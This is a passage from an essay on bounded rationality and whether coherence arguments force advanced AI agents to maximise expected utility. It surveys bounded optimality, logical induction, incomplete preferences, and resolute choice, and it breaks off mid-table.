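A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. It could try to work out how much thought each move deserves, but this also takes thought, and may be harder than choosing the move. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) avoids this regress by judging whole programs instead of single moves or deliberations.

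Fix a machine *M*, a set of environments **E** with a probability for each, and a utility function by which the designer scores the results. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) be the expected score of program *l*. A program is bounded-optimal if it has the highest expected score of all the programs the machine can run:

*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* that run on *M*.

Some program always meets this standard, whereas perfect rationality may be beyond every program. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

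They could find the best program for a simpler machine, which sorts mail. It reads the address on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, or it jams. In a simplified version, the machine has three rules for reading addresses:

| Rule | Running time | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

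The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. When it does, the machine uses the best answer it has finished. If it runs the quick rule and then the medium one, it has the quick answer from second 2 to second 7 and the medium answer after that, so its expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it runs only the slow rule, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. No order of the rules scores more than 0.25, and any program that scores 0.25 leaves the slow rule unfinished.

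An onlooker would see that the sorting machine never uses its most accurate method. Someone who can see that the next letter is nine seconds away knows that the slow rule would do better this time, but that person has information the machine lacks. An onlooker with no extra information might also foresee a mistake by spending a minute on one smudged address. According to Arbital, an advanced agent can work out anything that people can work out with little effort, but the machine could not spend a minute on each letter without jamming. An agent that makes millions of decisions may have to give each one less thought than a person watching only one decision can.

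Yudkowsky's argument lacked, among other things, an exact meaning for "as well as possible", and bounded optimality provides one. Expected utility is still the standard for choosing the program, but the program's own choices may be inconsistent if consistency would take too long. An onlooker can't learn from the definition what the best program does, and Russell and Subramanian expect the details of such programs to be "rather arcane".

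They also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, in complex enough environments, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as any program does on the original machine. For the mail sorter, one such program runs the best choice for a one-second deadline, then for two, four and eight seconds. On a machine four times as fast, it matches or beats the best program on the original machine for any pattern of arrivals. This standard is easier to meet, but an onlooker can infer even less from it, since programs that behave very differently can all meet it.

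### Thinking for just long enough

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people in what they call resource-rational analysis. The researcher states what a person is trying to achieve, lists the available mental procedures and the time and effort each takes, and works out which gives the best results once that time and effort are counted. If people behave as if they use that procedure, an apparent bias may result from using limited thought well.

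Suppose someone decides between two options by imagining how things might turn out. In each problem, one option turns out better 70 per cent of the time, but which one varies. The person's experience reflects these odds, but they have no direct access to the figure. They can only imagine one outcome at a time, which takes a second, and then choose whichever option came out ahead more often. Carrying out the choice takes another ten seconds.

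| Outcomes imagined | Chance of picking the option that turns out better | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 180 |
| 1 | 58% | 190 |
| 3 | 61% | 170 |
| 5 | 63% | 152 |

With one imagined outcome, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. More thought improves each decision but leaves time for fewer of them, so the best policy is to imagine a single outcome and act on it. An onlooker would see the person take the better option 70 per cent of the time, whereas an expected-utility maximiser with the same experience would take it every time.

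This policy makes sense only for new problems. If the same choice came up every morning, the person could remember which option usually won and always take it. An onlooker could suggest this, and Yudkowsky would expect a highly optimised agent to have thought of it already.

Anchoring is a harder case. People who estimate a quantity by starting from some number and adjusting it tend to stop too close to that number. Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues explain this as a sensible way to save effort, since each adjustment takes as much effort as the last but improves the estimate less. Suppose the right answer is 100, and people who start from 20 stop at 90 on average, while people who start from 180 stop at 110. An onlooker who knows the starting number can then predict whether the estimate will be too low or too high.

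But an agent that knew this about itself could add ten whenever it started from below, with almost no extra computation. Anchoring is the best use of effort only if this correction is not among the available procedures. Psychologists can use experiments to argue about which procedures people have. For a program that can rewrite itself, the list has no obvious end, and Yudkowsky expects such a program to find the kind of easy correction that people can think of. Resource-rational analysis is therefore a way of building models and does not by itself supply the general theory he wanted, because its predictions depend on a list of procedures, and the computation each requires, that the researcher must get elsewhere.

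### A price on changing one's mind

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) replace the list of procedures with one general cost. Before it thinks, their agent has some probability *p*₀(*a*) of taking each option *a*, which can be read as its habits. Thinking changes these probabilities to *p*(*a*), and the cost depends on how large the change is. Only a logarithmic cost satisfies their three assumptions: the cost of bringing about an event depends only on its probability, less probable events cost more to bring about, and a change made in two stages costs the same as one made all at once.

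If *U*(*a*) is the utility of option *a*, the agent does best by maximising its expected utility minus the cost of thinking:

Σ *p*(*a*)*U*(*a*) − (1/*b*) Σ *p*(*a*) log( *p*(*a*) / *p*₀(*a*) ).

The number *b* measures how cheap thought is. To find the best probabilities, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one option to another. If the move raised the total, the probabilities would not have been the best ones. So at the maximum, the quantity

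*U*(*a*) − (1/*b*) log( *p*(*a*) / *p*₀(*a*) )

must be the same for every option. Rearranging gives

*p*(*a*) = *p*₀(*a*) e^(*bU*(*a*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent has two options, with utilities 1 and 0, and is equally likely to take either before it thinks. After thinking, it takes the better one with probability e^*b* / (e^*b* + 1), which is about 62 per cent if *b* is 0.5 and about 88 per cent if *b* is 2. As *b* grows, the probability approaches 100 per cent and the agent becomes an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. With *b* at 2, going from 88 per cent to certainty would add 0.12 to its expected utility but 0.18 to the penalty for computation, so the agent does better by accepting some mistakes.

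This agent looks like an ideal agent with noise added until it has a habit. If it starts with a 90 per cent chance of taking the worse option and *b* is 2, thinking raises the probability of the better option only from 10 to 45 per cent. An onlooker who knows about the habit should therefore predict the worse choice, whereas noise that favoured neither option would leave the better choice more likely.

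The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) describes an agent that tries to maximise expected utility until it runs out of resources. To an external observer, it appears to maximise expected utility minus a penalty for thinking. Like Yudkowsky's description, this is a view from outside, but of different behaviour.

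Ortega and Braun illustrate the idea with an urn of balls numbered from 1 to 10, in which 10s are rare. The agent draws balls, puts each one back, and keeps the highest number it has seen. Each draw carries a penalty of 0.02, so the best policy is to stop after about 35 draws, when the expected gain from another draw no longer covers the penalty. Even then, there is about an even chance that the agent has not seen a 10. The agent follows a fixed rule, but its results look random to anyone who can't see the draws. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015), a later summary of the theory, notes that random sampling can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly without examining every option.

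This theory makes numerical predictions that an outsider can check, and it represents all the agent's limits with a single parameter, *b*. But nobody can yet calculate *b* from a machine's specifications, because Ortega and Braun leave open how their cost term relates to running time and memory. One parameter may also be too few, since they explain the choices in Allais's puzzle by suggesting that *b* might change with the context.

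Another problem with the formula, which older models of random choice share, is that adding a third option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of the first two. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a red bus or a train, and the bus company adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour. If all three options have equal starting probabilities, the commuter now takes each a third of the time, so adding a bus of a different colour has cut the train's share from a half to a third. Ortega and Braun can avoid this by letting the starting probabilities or *b* depend on which options are available, but then the modeller has to choose those as well.

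### Beliefs that nobody can exploit for ever

So far the agent has been uncertain about events, such as the arrival of a letter. A bounded agent is also uncertain about the results of calculations it has not finished. This uncertainty alone makes it incoherent, like the mathematician with her unproved conjecture.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed a weaker requirement than safety from every Dutch book. They require only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can profit without limit from an agent's beliefs.

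In this set-up, a reasoner posts a price each day for every statement in some formal language. The price is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true, and a share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow, mechanical process adds to a list of proved theorems. A trader is a program that looks at each day's prices and decides what to buy and sell. Its computing time on day *n* may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

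A trader's holdings on a given day have a value under each assignment of true or false to the statements that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over all days and all such assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit. This means the trader can gain any amount while risking only a fixed amount. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

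For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without end.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose at least one of two statements must be true, but it is impossible to prove which. If the reasoner sells shares in them at 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5, and together they are worth at least $10 whichever statement is true.

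Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can satisfy this criterion, and that many other properties follow from it. For instance, the price of any statement must settle, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever. Similar arguments show that in the limit the prices obey the axioms of probability. If the digits of π are too hard to predict, the reasoner learns to assign about 10 per cent probability to the claim that a distant digit is a 7. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from such a reasoner. They designed logical inductors to have two of these, and the other ten followed.

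An outsider who examined a logical inductor on any particular day could find inconsistencies like the one between the theorem and the lemma. But an inconsistency that followed a simple pattern could not last forever, because some trader would profit from it without limit. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim about prediction, with traders in place of human observers. Logical induction also comes closer than the other theories to the account of logical uncertainty that he lacked.

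However, the criterion sets no deadline, so a logical inductor may lose any finite amount to a trader before it learns. It would still be a logical inductor if its prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, because a trader can make only a finite profit in that time. No finite record of an agent's beliefs could therefore show that it violates the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes resources, converges slowly and does not make decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation it will need.

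### From beliefs to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to decisions. In each round, the agent chooses from a set of options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It competes with a set of simple programs, called hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward.

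A bounded rational inductive agent must meet two conditions. First, its average estimate must not exceed its average reward in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent may keep dismissing those promises only if it keeps testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total amount by which rewards fall short of the promises in those tests grows without limit.

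Oesterheld and colleagues use a series of bets on π to show how the conditions work together. In each round, the agent can take either a stated sum *x* between 0 and 1 or a payoff equal to some remote binary digit of π. The only guidance from expected utility theory, which assumes that the agent knows all mathematical truths, is to compute the digit and choose accordingly. This is impossible in practice if the digit is remote enough.

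One hypothesis is that taking *x* yields *x*. This is always true, so the agent can't go on rejecting it and must eventually expect at least *x*. Another is that taking the digit yields at least 0.49 on average. If the digits are unpredictable, the average is 0.5, so the agent must eventually expect at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the long run the agent must expect at least the larger of *x* and ½. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can only do so by nearly always taking *x* when *x* is above ½ and the digit when *x* is below ½. After enough rounds, an onlooker would see it treat the digits of π like tosses of a fair coin.

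A more general theorem applies when every round includes an option guaranteed to yield at least some amount, and a simple program can identify both the option and the amount. In the long run, the agent's average reward will then be at least the average guarantee. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against Dutch books and similar schemes. But the theory starts from numerical rewards, so it assumes the consistent scale of value that money-pump arguments are meant to establish. It also considers only the current round's reward, not how a choice affects later rounds.

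They also prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that meets the conditions for every hypothesis of a given speed must use more computation than those hypotheses, though it may need only slightly more. This supports one part of Yudkowsky's picture, that an agent outsiders can't improve on needs more computation than the outsiders put into their suggestions.

When several agents interact, an observer who knows that they all meet the theory's conditions may still be unable to predict how they will play. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two bounded rational inductive agents can learn to cooperate in this game. They can also settle arbitrarily close to any other pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone.

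Like logical induction, the theory concerns only the long run and puts no limit on early mistakes. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a theory of how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem "cannot exist". If they are right, a theory of bounded rationality can describe what an agent should learn over many decisions, but an onlooker cannot use one to work out which choice a well-designed agent must make today.

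### Inventing a cost to excuse a mistake

Critics can object that bounded rationality explains too much, because someone can always excuse a foolish act by saying that finding a better one would have taken too much computation. A defender of the agent that keeps paying for circular taxi rides could claim that noticing the loop would take more thought than the fares are worth. Ortega and Lee acknowledge that one can construct a quantity that any given behaviour maximises. In the information-cost model, an agent will appear to behave perfectly if we set its starting probabilities to match whatever it does and make it indifferent between its options.

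The objection succeeds only if someone chooses the penalty on computation after seeing the behaviour. Suppose an agent takes the better of two options 62 per cent of the time when their utilities are 1 and 0. With equal starting probabilities, this implies that *b* is 0.5. If the utilities then become 4 and 0, the same *b* implies that the agent will take the better option 88 per cent of the time. If it still does so only 62 per cent of the time, the model is wrong. A defender who replies that *b* must have fallen when the stakes rose has given up the prediction, unless they can say beforehand when *b* will change. Ortega and Braun's suggestion about Allais's puzzle needs a rule, stated in advance, for when *b* changes before it can count as an explanation.

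The theories of logical induction and bounded inductive agents have no adjustable penalty for computation, but no finite series of mistakes can refute them either. To test them on an actual system, we would first need to know how quickly the system should have learned.

Unlike with people, researchers can often measure directly how much time and memory a computer program needs to make a decision. Limited time is a good reason for the mail sorter not to use its best rule, because anybody can time the rules and check that the slow one takes seven seconds. The same kind of check would show that limited computation doesn't justify the taxi rides, because a program can notice the loop by remembering only where it has been and what it has paid, which takes a few bytes of memory and a fraction of a second.

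## The case that an agent can avoid losses without complete preferences

An agent can notice that it is paying for taxis in a circle without having a utility function. In his 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley claims more generally that an agent can avoid dominated strategies even if no utility function represents its preferences. He disputes the step in Yudkowsky's argument from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility.

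### What the cited theorems prove

The step requires a theorem showing that any agent that doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Thornley reviewed the results that writers on AI usually cite and found that none of them proves this.

| Result | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Some utility function represents any preferences that obey the four axioms | Any mention of losses |
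| Savage | The same kind of result, with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences | Any mention of losses |
| Bolker and Jeffrey | Another representation theorem of the same kind | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book theorems | Degrees of belief that break the probability axioms expose an agent to a certain loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that obey certain conditions have the structure of probabilities | Any mention of losses or preferences |
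| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive |

The complete class theorem comes closest. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe, such as a doctor's plan to prescribe one drug if a test is positive and another if it is negative. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. The theorem connects domination with expected utility, but it assumes the agent can already rank all the results.

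Even for such an agent, the connection can break down in longer games. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up post, describes a game in which the player can pass or can choose any whole number by counting up to it, one turn at a time. The player loses if the number matches a hidden one and wins otherwise. Passing is undominated, because every number loses in the one case where it is the hidden number. But passing never maximises expected utility. Suppose that winning is worth *w* more than passing, and losing is worth *l* less. If the player gives probability *p*(*k*) to the hidden number being *k*, choosing *k* is better than passing by

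(1 − *p*(*k*)) · *w* − *p*(*k*) · *l* = *w* − *p*(*k*)(*w* + *l*),

which is positive whenever *p*(*k*) is less than *w*/(*w* + *l*). There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to 1, so some number always meets this condition.

This counterexample matters less for actual machines because it needs infinitely many numbers. According to the post, the complete class theorem settles the question for single-turn games, but the question remains open for games with a fixed maximum length.

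Many readers disliked Thornley's title. They said that there are obviously theorems about coherence and that nobody expects a theorem to have no assumptions. Thornley was happy for people to use the phrase "coherence theorems" as they liked, provided they didn't claim that avoiding losses alone implies expected utility maximization.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that money pumps can justify the assumptions of the complete class theorem. He used circular trades to argue for transitivity. For completeness, he would find two goods that the agent could not compare and swap them in whichever direction helped complete a losing cycle. He did not expect the agent to object, since it has no preference between them. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent that lacks a preference would accept every such swap.

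### Lacking a preference without being indifferent

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. One is indifference. Suppose an agent can choose between two pots that each contain $10. It doesn't mind which it gets, but if one pot held an extra dollar, it would prefer that one. This agent is indifferent between the original pots, and its preferences can still be complete.

Now suppose the agent is choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. It again prefers neither, but it might still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, meaning a lack of preference that persists when one option becomes slightly better or slightly worse.

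No utility function can represent a gap. If the egg and the album had equal utilities, the agent would prefer the egg with a dollar to the album. If their utilities were unequal, the agent would already prefer one to the other.

An agent that must choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences. If it picks the album over the egg today, it has shown only that it was willing to take the album. It may have picked arbitrarily, and it may pick the egg tomorrow.

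Gustafsson's other money-pump arguments, for transitivity, independence and continuity, all assume complete preferences, so they do not apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

Readers of Thornley's post suggested that an AI system might have gaps in its preferences because comparing every pair of options would take too much computation, or because it was trained to imitate people and copied their gaps. Another reader could not imagine an advanced system with a gap that mattered, since it would work out whether the egg or the album was worth more, but this assumes that the question has an answer.

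### A losing trade and a rule against it

Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and knows that it can swap A for B, and that if it does, it can then swap B for A−.

Nothing in the agent's preferences rules out either swap. If it accepts both, it starts with the egg and a dollar and ends with only the egg. This strategy is dominated, because the agent could have kept A throughout. The philosopher Ruth Chang described this money pump in 1997.

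But the agent's preferences don't require either swap, whereas an agent with circular preferences wants each taxi ride. An agent with a gap in its preferences can refuse the second swap without giving up anything it prefers. Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A when it took the album, and A− is worse than A, so it keeps the album.

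Thornley sketches a proof that, under three assumptions, the rule never makes the agent act against its own preferences. The assumptions are that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and that it can work out its later choices and take them into account when making earlier ones (backward induction).

Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because X ≻ Y. Obeying the rule would go against the agent's preferences only if Y ≻ Z. But X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z imply X ≻ Z, so both remaining options would be worse than X. An agent that knew this choice was coming would have taken X. The same reasoning works for more than three options.

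Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump, meant to force an agent with gaps in its preferences to take a loss. It assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still ahead. If so, trading the album for the plain egg cannot be irrational, whatever the agent gave up earlier, so the mistake must have been giving up the egg and the dollar.

Thornley answers that a forecast about AI needs a different premise, that advanced agents will not in fact let past choices influence later ones. An agent that follows his rule does let them, and with good reason, because this protects it from losses. Gustafsson's principle may be right about rationality and still be a poor way to predict what a machine will do.

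### Comparing whole plans

Thornley's rule depends only on what the agent has already turned down, so the agent can still make another kind of mistake. Let A+ be the egg with two dollars. Suppose the agent holds A and knows that it can swap A for B and then B for A+. If it keeps A, it misses a guaranteed gain. The rule allows this because the agent has not yet turned anything down when it gets the first offer.

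Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) fixes this problem with a formal version of the idea. The agent in the paper compares whole plans instead of single swaps. It sets aside any plan that is worse than another available plan. Among the rest, it avoids any that was worse than an alternative at an earlier stage, and then it picks freely. In the example, the agent sets aside the plan of keeping A because it is worse than the plan that ends with A+. The agent may still stop at B, which is not worse than A+.

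Petersen proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. The result holds if the agent predicts its own later choices or commits to a plan at the start, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. It also holds if the agent rethinks its plan at every step, provided the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they contain no loop with a strict preference in it, such as the loop behind the taxi rides.

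This answers Yudkowsky's challenge in the comments, at least for agents that can describe the choices ahead of them. He had compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Petersen's agent acts on its preferences and takes every guaranteed improvement available.

### When the next offer is a surprise

Real agents rarely know what offers are coming. A reader of *There are no coherence theorems* suggested that an agent without that knowledge would do better to have complete preferences. Thornley replied that complete preferences don't protect an agent from surprises either, because an agent that has them might pass up A in the hope of getting A+ and then be offered only A− or something worse. But he also said he had become less convinced that we can assume advanced AI systems will know their future trades.

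The problem is less serious than it looks if the agent can always keep what it has. Suppose it holds H, which is not worse than anything it has turned down, and a stranger unexpectedly offers N. If Thornley's rule forbids N, then N is worse than some option X it turned down earlier. If N were also better than H, then X ≻ N ≻ H, and by transitivity X ≻ H, which contradicts the assumption that H is not worse than anything the agent has turned down. So the rule never makes the agent refuse an improvement, and whatever it holds after the offer is still not worse than anything it has turned down. The agent needs no foresight, but its preferences must be transitive.

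An agent whose preferences are not transitive can lose money if it does not foresee the trades it will be offered. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It picks C over A, then pays a penny to swap C for B and another penny to swap B for A. It could have taken A at the start and kept both pennies. Thornley first answered that an agent that foresaw the offers would have taken A immediately, but he accepted that this money pump seems to work on an agent that did not foresee them. Ignorance of future trades therefore gives some reason to expect transitive preferences, but not yet a reason to expect complete ones.

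The rule can also cause trouble when the agent cannot keep what it has. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* imagined a woman who turns down her first suitor, finds every later one worse, and refuses them all because of the rule. To deal with cases like this, Thornley had already limited the rule to situations where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option. The woman has learned that no better suitor is coming, so the rule allows her to accept a later one.

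The amendment creates a problem because agents learn something new almost all the time, and irrelevant news between two swaps should not free the agent to accept A−. Petersen's agent avoids this by comparing whole plans, which can specify what to do after each piece of news.

Avoiding losses in this way also requires an agent with gaps in its preferences to remember the options it has refused, although it can forget any that is worse than another refused option. An agent with a complete ranking doesn't need this record, because it can choose from the ranking alone. One reader thought Thornley should ask whether that memory could be put to better use. This matters for an agent with limited resources, but constructing a complete ranking also takes computation, and nobody in the exchange worked out which uses more resources.

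### Committees whose members each have a veto

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, had reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse, but will swap either for a pizza with both toppings.

One can think of this agent as a committee of two members, each with an ordinary utility function and a veto over any change that lowers it. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. Swapping pepperoni for mushroom would make one member worse off, so the committee rejects the swap. Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles, as long as the number of possible outcomes is finite.

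The committee may be only a way of describing the agent, with no separate members inside it. In a related result, *The shape of incomplete preferences* by Nau removes completeness from a standard set of axioms and finds that a set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, represents the resulting preferences.

Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. A market may offer no way to make free money, yet it generally has no utility function. The trades it will accept depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on earlier events. The traders will never spontaneously agree to redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another. If markets are the standard example of a system under relentless pressure to remove losses, the fact that they can lack a utility function counts against Yudkowsky's view.

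But a committee that accepts only what it prefers to what it has will also miss gains. If it is offered B for A and then A+ for B, it vetoes the first swap, so it can't make the second and gain the dollar. Thornley pointed this out, and the same weakness led Wentworth to change his mind.

### Filling the gaps by contract

Wentworth credits a colleague, Nate, with persuading him that the members of such a committee would make deals. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, work through a case in which the two of them share a pizza. Each can veto a change of topping, and their utilities are these:

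| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, John vetoes the trade, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They could agree to give up both vetoes. John would then sometimes get anchovy instead of mushroom, and David would sometimes get pepperoni instead of anchovy, but the two trades together would turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni ones.

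Whether this helps both depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that on 100 evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on 300 evenings they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes completely, David loses too much anchovy. So they draw lots when they sign, and David gives up his veto with a probability of only one third. On average, the results are as follows:

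| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total utility | John's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 100 | 300 | 900 | 1,000 |
| John gives up his, David draws lots | 0 | 300 | 100 | 1,100 | 600 |

The lottery leaves the amount of anchovy unchanged and turns 100 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell argue that some lottery of this kind exists whenever an agent prefers B to A and has a gap between C and each of them. It works by raising the chances of moving from A to C and from C to B until the gains and losses of C cancel out. If there is no such trio of options, a utility function already describes the agent. They conclude that an agent with gaps has an incentive to fill them by contract, commitment or self-modification.

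That would restore the pressure toward complete preferences that Yudkowsky's argument needs. Even if nobody exploited the agent, a designer or a training process that rewarded better outcomes would favour a version with no gaps in its preferences.

The argument is informal, and its authors list several weaknesses. David and John consider future offers when they sign the contract but ignore them when they trade. If they disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no lottery that both find attractive. And if they can swap one topping for another in the hope of a later swap, the value of each topping changes over time, so the contract has to change too.

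Petersen objected that the gain comes from the committee's veto, not from the gap in its preferences. The committee refuses any swap that is not an immediate improvement, so it can gain from a contract that lets it pass through anchovy on the way to pepperoni. An agent that compares whole plans can already take that route when the plan is a sure improvement, and no contract could then give it something it certainly prefers. He also warned against assuming that an agent with gaps in its preferences contains members who can bargain.

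On the narrow question of whether avoiding losses requires complete preferences, Petersen's result is stronger than the contracting argument because only Petersen's comes with proofs. But it doesn't show that training will produce agents that follow his rule. If training instead produces something closer to a committee with vetoes, it will have an incentive to fill the gaps in its preferences.

### Could an observer see the gap?

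Yudkowsky's claim is about how an agent looks from outside, and an agent that follows Thornley's rule can look as if it has complete preferences. It gave up A for the album and now refuses A−. An agent that preferred the album to A, or was indifferent between them, would do the same.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Thornley's post, thought that such an agent's preferences would look complete if it ran for long enough, because every refusal limits what it may accept later. Thornley agreed that the agent must act as if its preferences were complete after a wide enough variety of decisions, but thought this might take a very long time or never happen.

 

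Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is to model how an AI behaves rather than how it decides. He says this only in a note, without arguing for it. The suspicion fits his definition of preferences as dispositions to choose, but even on that definition, a gap in preferences can have observable effects on behaviour.

Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album, accepts a free dollar, and then swaps the album and the dollar for the egg. Thornley's rule allows this because the egg is not worse than anything the agent has turned down. But no utility function over these items fits these choices. The first swap requires the album to be worth at least as much as the egg, and the last requires the egg to be worth at least as much as the album with a dollar. Together they imply that the album is worth at least as much as the album with a dollar, but the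 agent prefers having the dollar.

Petersen suggests another test, which uses separate choices. An observer first offers A+, A and B, and the agent sometimes takes A+ and sometimes B, but never A. The agent could be indifferent between A+ and B, or it could have a gap between them. To find out which, the observer offers A+, B and B+, where B+ is the album with a dollar. An indifferent agent would always take B+, while an agent with a gap would sometimes take A+.

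Both tests depend on the agent varying its choices. If it chooses the album whenever it faces a gap, it will look to an observer like an agent that prefers albums. An agent that always keeps what it has is easier to detect, provided the observer can vary which item it starts with. It will refuse to trade the egg for the album and a dollar, and it will also refuse to trade the album for the egg and a dollar. No utility function over the items alone allows both refusals.

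Economists have also looked for gaps in people's preferences. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show that data on a population's choices can sometimes rule out the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure how incomplete a person's preferences are and work out how this incompleteness would affect a simple investment choice.

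A gap in an agent's preferences can also be visible beforehand and disappear once the agent acts. Petersen imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Observers cannot tell which it will choose until it starts walking. Wentworth objected that this concedes the practical point, because the agent then behaves as if it had complete preferences. The disagreement affects Thornley's proposal to use such gaps to keep AI systems willing to be shut down.

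Petersen proved a limit on how far the gaps in an agent's preferences can close when it meets options it had not known about. Suppose its options fall into classes, such as an egg plus various sums of money and an album plus various sums, and it can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. Then at least as many options as there are classes will always remain open to an arbitrary choice. The proof does not apply if the agent can compare some options across classes, for example if it would prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album.

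An observer who knows about a gap in an agent's preferences may still be unsure what it implies when the agent faces a gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the box on the right. That box now offers the same chances of the same prizes, plus a dollar, which seems a good reason to take it. But however the coin landed, the agent would be comparing the egg with the album, and a dollar doesn't settle that comparison. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational agent must prefer the box with the dollar. An agent that reasons this way will take the right-hand box every time, so an observer could predict its choice even though neither the observer nor the agent can say whether it would rather have the egg or the album.

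## The case for decision rules other than expected utility

An agent can rank every pair of options and still not maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides expected utility theory into three parts: a utility function, a probability function, and a rule that values each option at the probability-weighted average of its utilities. Critics have proposed a replacement for each part. Agents that use these replacements violate independence or continuity, but many can avoid a sure loss if they plan ahead in the right way.

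### Keeping to a plan

In Yudkowsky's switch trade, an agent with Allais's preferences pays a penny to move a switch from A to B, then pays another to move it back once the tens die shows 9. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen described an agent that would refuse the second offer. The agent practices what he called resolute choice, which means it compares whole plans before anything happens, picks the best one, and carries it out even if another choice later looks better by itself.

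For an agent with these preferences, the best plan is to move the switch to B and leave it there. When the die shows 9 and the second offer arrives, the agent declines and keeps its penny.

| Number rolled | Never touches the switch | Moves it and moves it back | Moves it and keeps to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
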